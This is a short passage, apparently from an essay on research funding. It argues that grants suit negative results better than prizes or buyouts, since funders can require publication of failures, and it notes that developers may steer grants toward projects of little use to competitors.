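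Grants suit negative results better than prizes or buyouts do. A prize pays nothing to a team that shows an approach doesn't work, and a buyout requires a working invention. A funder that pays for experiments in advance can require researchers to publish every failure. This would create a public record of failed approaches, though it would not make public the records that developers already hold. A developer could also accept grants only for projects whose results would be of little use to its competitors.
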